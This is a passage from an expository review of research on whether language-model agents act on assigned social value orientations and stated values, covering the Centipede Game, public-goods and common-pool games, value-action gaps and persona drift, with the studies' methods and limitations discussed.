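ASVO is closer to the reward that McKee and colleagues used, which penalised an agent when the split of rewards departed from a target angle. Both describe how well off the two sides should be relative to each other. This is a sensible social preference to model, but it is closer to a preference for a certain degree of equality than to SVO.

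It also changes less with context than the moving angle suggests. The permitted range, which represents Felix's personality, stays the same whether he is with his brother or a stranger. The language model may treat them differently because it has learned how people usually treat their brothers, but the formula doesn't require it to. A designer could give each agent a separate range for each kind of relationship. The angles that Forbes and colleagues measured would be a reasonable place to start, once someone had replaced satisfaction with a measure of weight.

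## Do language-model agents act on the social preferences they are given?

In most of the designs so far, a social preference is a number in a formula. The program applies it whenever it compares two actions, so Felix's agent can't overlook it. Language-model agents often get the preference as a written instruction instead, although ASVO, the design with the moving angle, combines instructions with a calculation. An instruction doesn't fix how much Elliot's payoff will count, so researchers have to find that out by watching what the agent does.

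In a test from *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a model divided money with another player. It gave away 49.1% on average when the prompt described a generous person and 22.1% when the prompt described a selfish one. The instruction changed the model's behaviour, but the word "selfish" didn't produce a weight of zero on the other player's payoff, because an individualist in the SVO formula would give nothing. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) reports that slight changes to a prompt can also significantly affect a model's decisions.

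### Taking or passing

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, tested whether language models play more like people when their prompts contain real people's SVO answers. They used the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns to end the game or pass. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. Whoever ends the game takes 75% of the pot and leaves the other player 25%. If Felix moves first, the payoffs are:

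| Turn | Who chooses | Felix gets if the game ends here | Elliot gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Felix | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | Elliot | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | Felix | 90 | 30 |
| 4 | Elliot | 40 | 120 |
| 5 | Felix | 150 | 50 |
| 6 | Elliot | 60 | 180 |
| Final pass, zero-end version | | 0 | 0 |
| Final pass, fair-end version | | 140 | 140 |

If two selfish players reason backwards from the end, the game ends on the first turn. Elliot would take 180 on turn 6, leaving Felix 60, so Felix would take 150 on turn 5. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. Concern for others can keep the game going. In the fair-end version, if Elliot passes on the final turn, he gets 40 less and Felix gets 80 more, so Elliot passes if λ, his weight on Felix's outcome, is above 0.5.

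The human data came from an earlier experiment with 164 people in the zero-end game and 162 in the fair-end game. Saponara and colleagues presented each turn to eight language models, including GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B and two sizes of Qwen3.5, and recorded the probability that each model would take. Without any SVO information, several models took almost every time. Most models played the two versions similarly, whereas the prospect of a fair ending had made people more cooperative.

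The researchers then added a profile to each prompt. It listed someone's six answers on the Slider Measure, the resulting angle and its category, and told the model to act accordingly. They repeated this for 56 profiles from the human sample and averaged the results according to how common each profile was. The error here is the average gap between a model's probability of taking and the human one:

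| | Zero-end | Fair-end |
|---|---|---|
| Error without profiles | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Error with profiles | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Average reduction per model | 25% | 36% |

The models did respond to the content of the profiles, and more prosocial profiles generally made taking less likely. The curves that Saponara and colleagues fitted imply that on turn 3 of the fair-end game, the chance of taking is about 70% with a profile of 8° and about 35% with a profile of 37°, both common scores among people. The one exception was the last turn of the zero-end game, where more prosocial profiles made taking slightly more likely. This makes sense because passing would leave both players with nothing.

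The reductions make the fit to human behaviour look better than it is. In the zero-end game, even with profiles, only two models came closer to human behaviour than a player that tossed a coin on every turn. In the fair-end game, all but three did. Part of the improvement may come from blending 56 sets of answers, since that makes a model that nearly always takes look less extreme. A control with irrelevant personal details in place of SVO answers would show how much.

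A good fit doesn't mean the model understood the game, either. GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest error in the fair-end game, about 0.1, but its chance of passing the comprehension test given to human players was below 23%. It almost always missed the question about what the second player receives if the first player takes on turn 3. All eight models answered without reasoning first, unlike many current agents.

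For someone designing a personal assistant, the biggest limitation is that the errors measure differences between whole populations. A model could match the population overall and still be wrong about most of the individuals in it. The human data include both SVO scores and play, so the researchers could have checked whether a model with Felix's profile plays as Felix did.

Saponara and colleagues also gave the Slider Measure to the models without profiles. Asking a model to predict a participant's choice, rather than to choose as a participant, tended to raise its average angle and moved GPT-5.4 from self-interested to prosocial. Reversing the order of the options tended to lower the angle, though it raised GPT-5.4's. The models' own angles didn't predict how they played without profiles. Saponara and colleagues reasonably conclude that a model doesn't need a stable SVO of its own to act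 out someone else's.

They describe this as the first use of SVO to condition language models in strategic games, but Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, had already given SVO profiles to players in Port of Mars. In this game, five settlers divide their time between maintaining a shared base and collecting points for themselves. In a first check with simple lists of traits, players prompted to be selfish spent 8.3 units of time on the base, while those prompted to be cooperative spent 40.8. The prompts may also have exaggerated differences between people. When Slumbers and colleagues prompted players with four cultural outlooks, the use of cards that earn points at the base's expense ranged from 4% to 15%, compared with 8% to 14% among people with those outlooks.

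### Separating what an agent wants from how it plans

An agent's motives are hard to infer from its play. If Felix's agent contributes little to a common fund, it may care little about Elliot, or it may not have worked out that contributing would pay off later. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate both at once. (Abels and Lenaerts also worked on the Centipede study.) The part of their model that represents what the agent wants is, apart from a scaling factor:

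utility = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − e × gap between the payoffs + v × environmental outcome

The weights m and v and the size of e add up to 1. The altruism share, a, is 0 for an agent that ignores its partner and 0.5 for one that weighs itself and its partner equally, like an SVO of 45°. A positive e makes the agent dislike inequality, a preference the SVO formula can't represent.

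Five more numbers describe how the agent decides: how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, how reliably it picks the option it values most, how inclined it is to repeat its last action, and how often it chooses at random. For each combination of these numbers and the weights, the program calculates how likely an agent with those settings would be to make all the observed choices, and it favours the combinations that make those choices most likely. Final rounds are especially informative because there are no later rounds for the agent to overlook. If it still contributes little when contributing would lower its own payoff and help its partner, low altruism is a better explanation than short-sightedness. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that different combinations can still explain the same choices.

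They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games of up to five rounds:

- In the public goods game, contributing costs the player something and benefits the partner more.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose money if their joint contribution is too small.
- In the common-pool game, both draw on a stock that renews itself but can collapse.

The choices also had environmental effects, which the prompt listed separately from money. The partner followed a fixed rule, which the prompt included. The same models also answered 15 sets of questions designed to measure preferences, ten established and five new.

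Without any instructions about what to value, all three language models looked generous in the questions, weighting their own and their partner's payoffs about equally, but their estimated altruism was close to zero in all three games. Poor planning across rounds can't explain the difference, because a model fitted to the question answers consistently underestimated how much money the agents would make for themselves in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for. The language models may treat a game as something to win, or a partner with an announced rule may seem to them more like a program than a person.

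Abels and colleagues then wrote instructions for 24 personas, 23 of which had defined target weights. Overall, the estimated weights followed the targets closely, with correlations of 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the questions. Averages for particular targets show where the instructions worked less well:

| Instructed weight | Estimate from games | Estimate from questions |
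|---|---|---|
| Altruism 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Money 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The agents followed extreme instructions well, but in the games they hardly distinguished between giving money a third of the weight and giving it half. Correlations can be high despite this, because many of the targets are extreme. The same instruction could also work in one game but not in another. Personas told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the common-pool game.

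Preferences inferred from one game were useful in the others. Weights estimated in two different games generally agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with the instructions, and sometimes better. A model fitted in one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as an ideal planner with the instructed weights. The collective-risk game gave the best predictions for the other two. However, the ideal planner is easy to beat because it makes no allowance for mistakes. The fitted models carried over the agent's habits as well as its preferences, so their accuracy alone doesn't show how much the preferences contributed.

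### From stated values to actions

Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025), in *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, told models to adopt each of Schwartz's ten values and scored how well their answers matched the assigned value. Gemini averaged 0.77 in English and 0.58 in Japanese. Gemini did better when the prompt addressed it as "you", while GPT tended to do better with the third person. Designers therefore can't assume that an instruction that works in one language or with one model will work in another.

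In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria. They then had the models choose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. The two answers conflicted in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model. In one example, a model disagreed with seeking social power at work in India, then chose to make decisions for the whole team.

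Shen and colleagues call the gap substantial, partly because of agreement scores as low as 0.18. Those scores mostly reflect how well a model's rare disagreements match up, so they make the gap look larger than the percentages do. Also, a language model wrote the actions, and human annotators judged only 88% of a sample correct, so faulty actions could account for some of the conflicts.

One might expect a model to act on its values more consistently if it reasons first. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested this with a collection of 4,941 requests for advice. Each model said which of Schwartz's values the advice should encourage, then wrote a reply either immediately or after reasoning in steps. On a shared set of 500 requests, agreement between the stated values and the reply was:

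| Model | Immediate reply | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Random labels would score about 0.30. Reasoning lowered agreement slightly in three of the four models. The scoring is strict, because a reply that leaves out a value counts as neutral towards it, even though good advice may need to mention only two or three of the ten values.

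Rakshit and colleagues also built a program that compares a model's text with a target set of values and rewrites it. Correcting the final reply worked better than correcting the reasoning behind it. But the program detects values with the same automatic judge that scores the results, which favors any method that edits the scored text.

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, studied whether agents keep their assigned values in a simulated society. They based about 1,200 personas on respondents to the World Values Survey, which places people on one scale from traditional to secular and another from a focus on survival to a focus on self-expression. The personas held 3,895 conversations on topics such as water limits for farmers and the cost of university. A language model then judged which values each persona had expressed.

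| Model | Expressed assigned values at first | Same, without demographic details | Values drifted later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 71.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 68.3% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 39.0% | 6.4% |

Most personas failed to express their assigned values in their first two conversations, and few changed much after that. Personas told to be persuasive were especially likely to fail. The share of moderates, those in the middle of both scales, fell from 19.8% at the start to between 6.6% and 13.0% by the end.

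Age, religion, occupation and other details seem to have made the models portray the assigned values less accurately, but the choice of personas may explain part of the difference. The runs without those details used only 82 personas, chosen to cover the combinations of values evenly, so they probably included fewer moderates, who were the hardest to portray. A short conversation about farm policy may also leave little room for a persona's views on tradition.

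### Giving an assistant its user's preference

Choosing a model whose preferences resemble the user's is unlikely to be enough to make it weigh other people's interests as the user would. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to them predicted new choices with 94% accuracy. Zhou and Ackerman then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time.

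So the designer should tell the assistant directly how to treat other people, and probably leave out biographical details that don't bear on the choice. The designer should then test it on decisions like those it will face, because its questionnaire answers may not predict them. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from models' choices described their actions substantially better than the preferences they stated. The tests should include moderate levels of concern for others, because most people are neither wholly selfish nor wholly altruistic and the agents handled moderate instructions worst. Abels and colleagues assigned altruism levels of 0, 0.5 and 1, but someone with a λ of 0.5 has an altruism share of one third, which lies between the first two.

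If the exact weight matters, keeping it out of the prompt may be safer. The language model could estimate what each option would do for Felix and for Elliot, and a short program could apply Felix's λ and choose. This restores the guarantee that the older designs had, although wrong estimates would still lead to wrong choices. Another option is to train agents on examples to follow a chosen kind of preference, as *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) does. This would suit a general policy better than the quirks of one user.

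The designer cannot tell from these results what the assistant will do when both Felix's preference and a rule apply, because the Centipede Game and the three games that Abels and colleagues used contain no explicit norm. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) reports that agents say they are more willing to help where normative expectations are high and less willing where helping is costly, but those are statements of intent.

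Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, came closer to testing a norm in action. They had 225 agents choose where to live among nine districts. Residents were best off in a half-full district, and better off in one slightly over half full than in one slightly under, so a move could benefit one agent but lower the group's total welfare. Some models, such as o3-mini, put themselves first but became more altruistic when agents could post and endorse messages on a shared board. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 favoured the group even without the board. The researchers call this altruism inherent, but they instructed every agent to consider the group's welfare as well as its own.

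The board carried messages from other agents, not a rule with a stated condition and sanction, and nobody assigned the agents different levels of concern for others. The fishing agents that voted on norms started with altruistic or selfish beliefs, but they wrote the norms themselves, so the rule could differ between groups. A test closer to Fleur's would give every agent the same mask rule, vary only the SVO profile in the prompt, then rerun the same agents without the rule.
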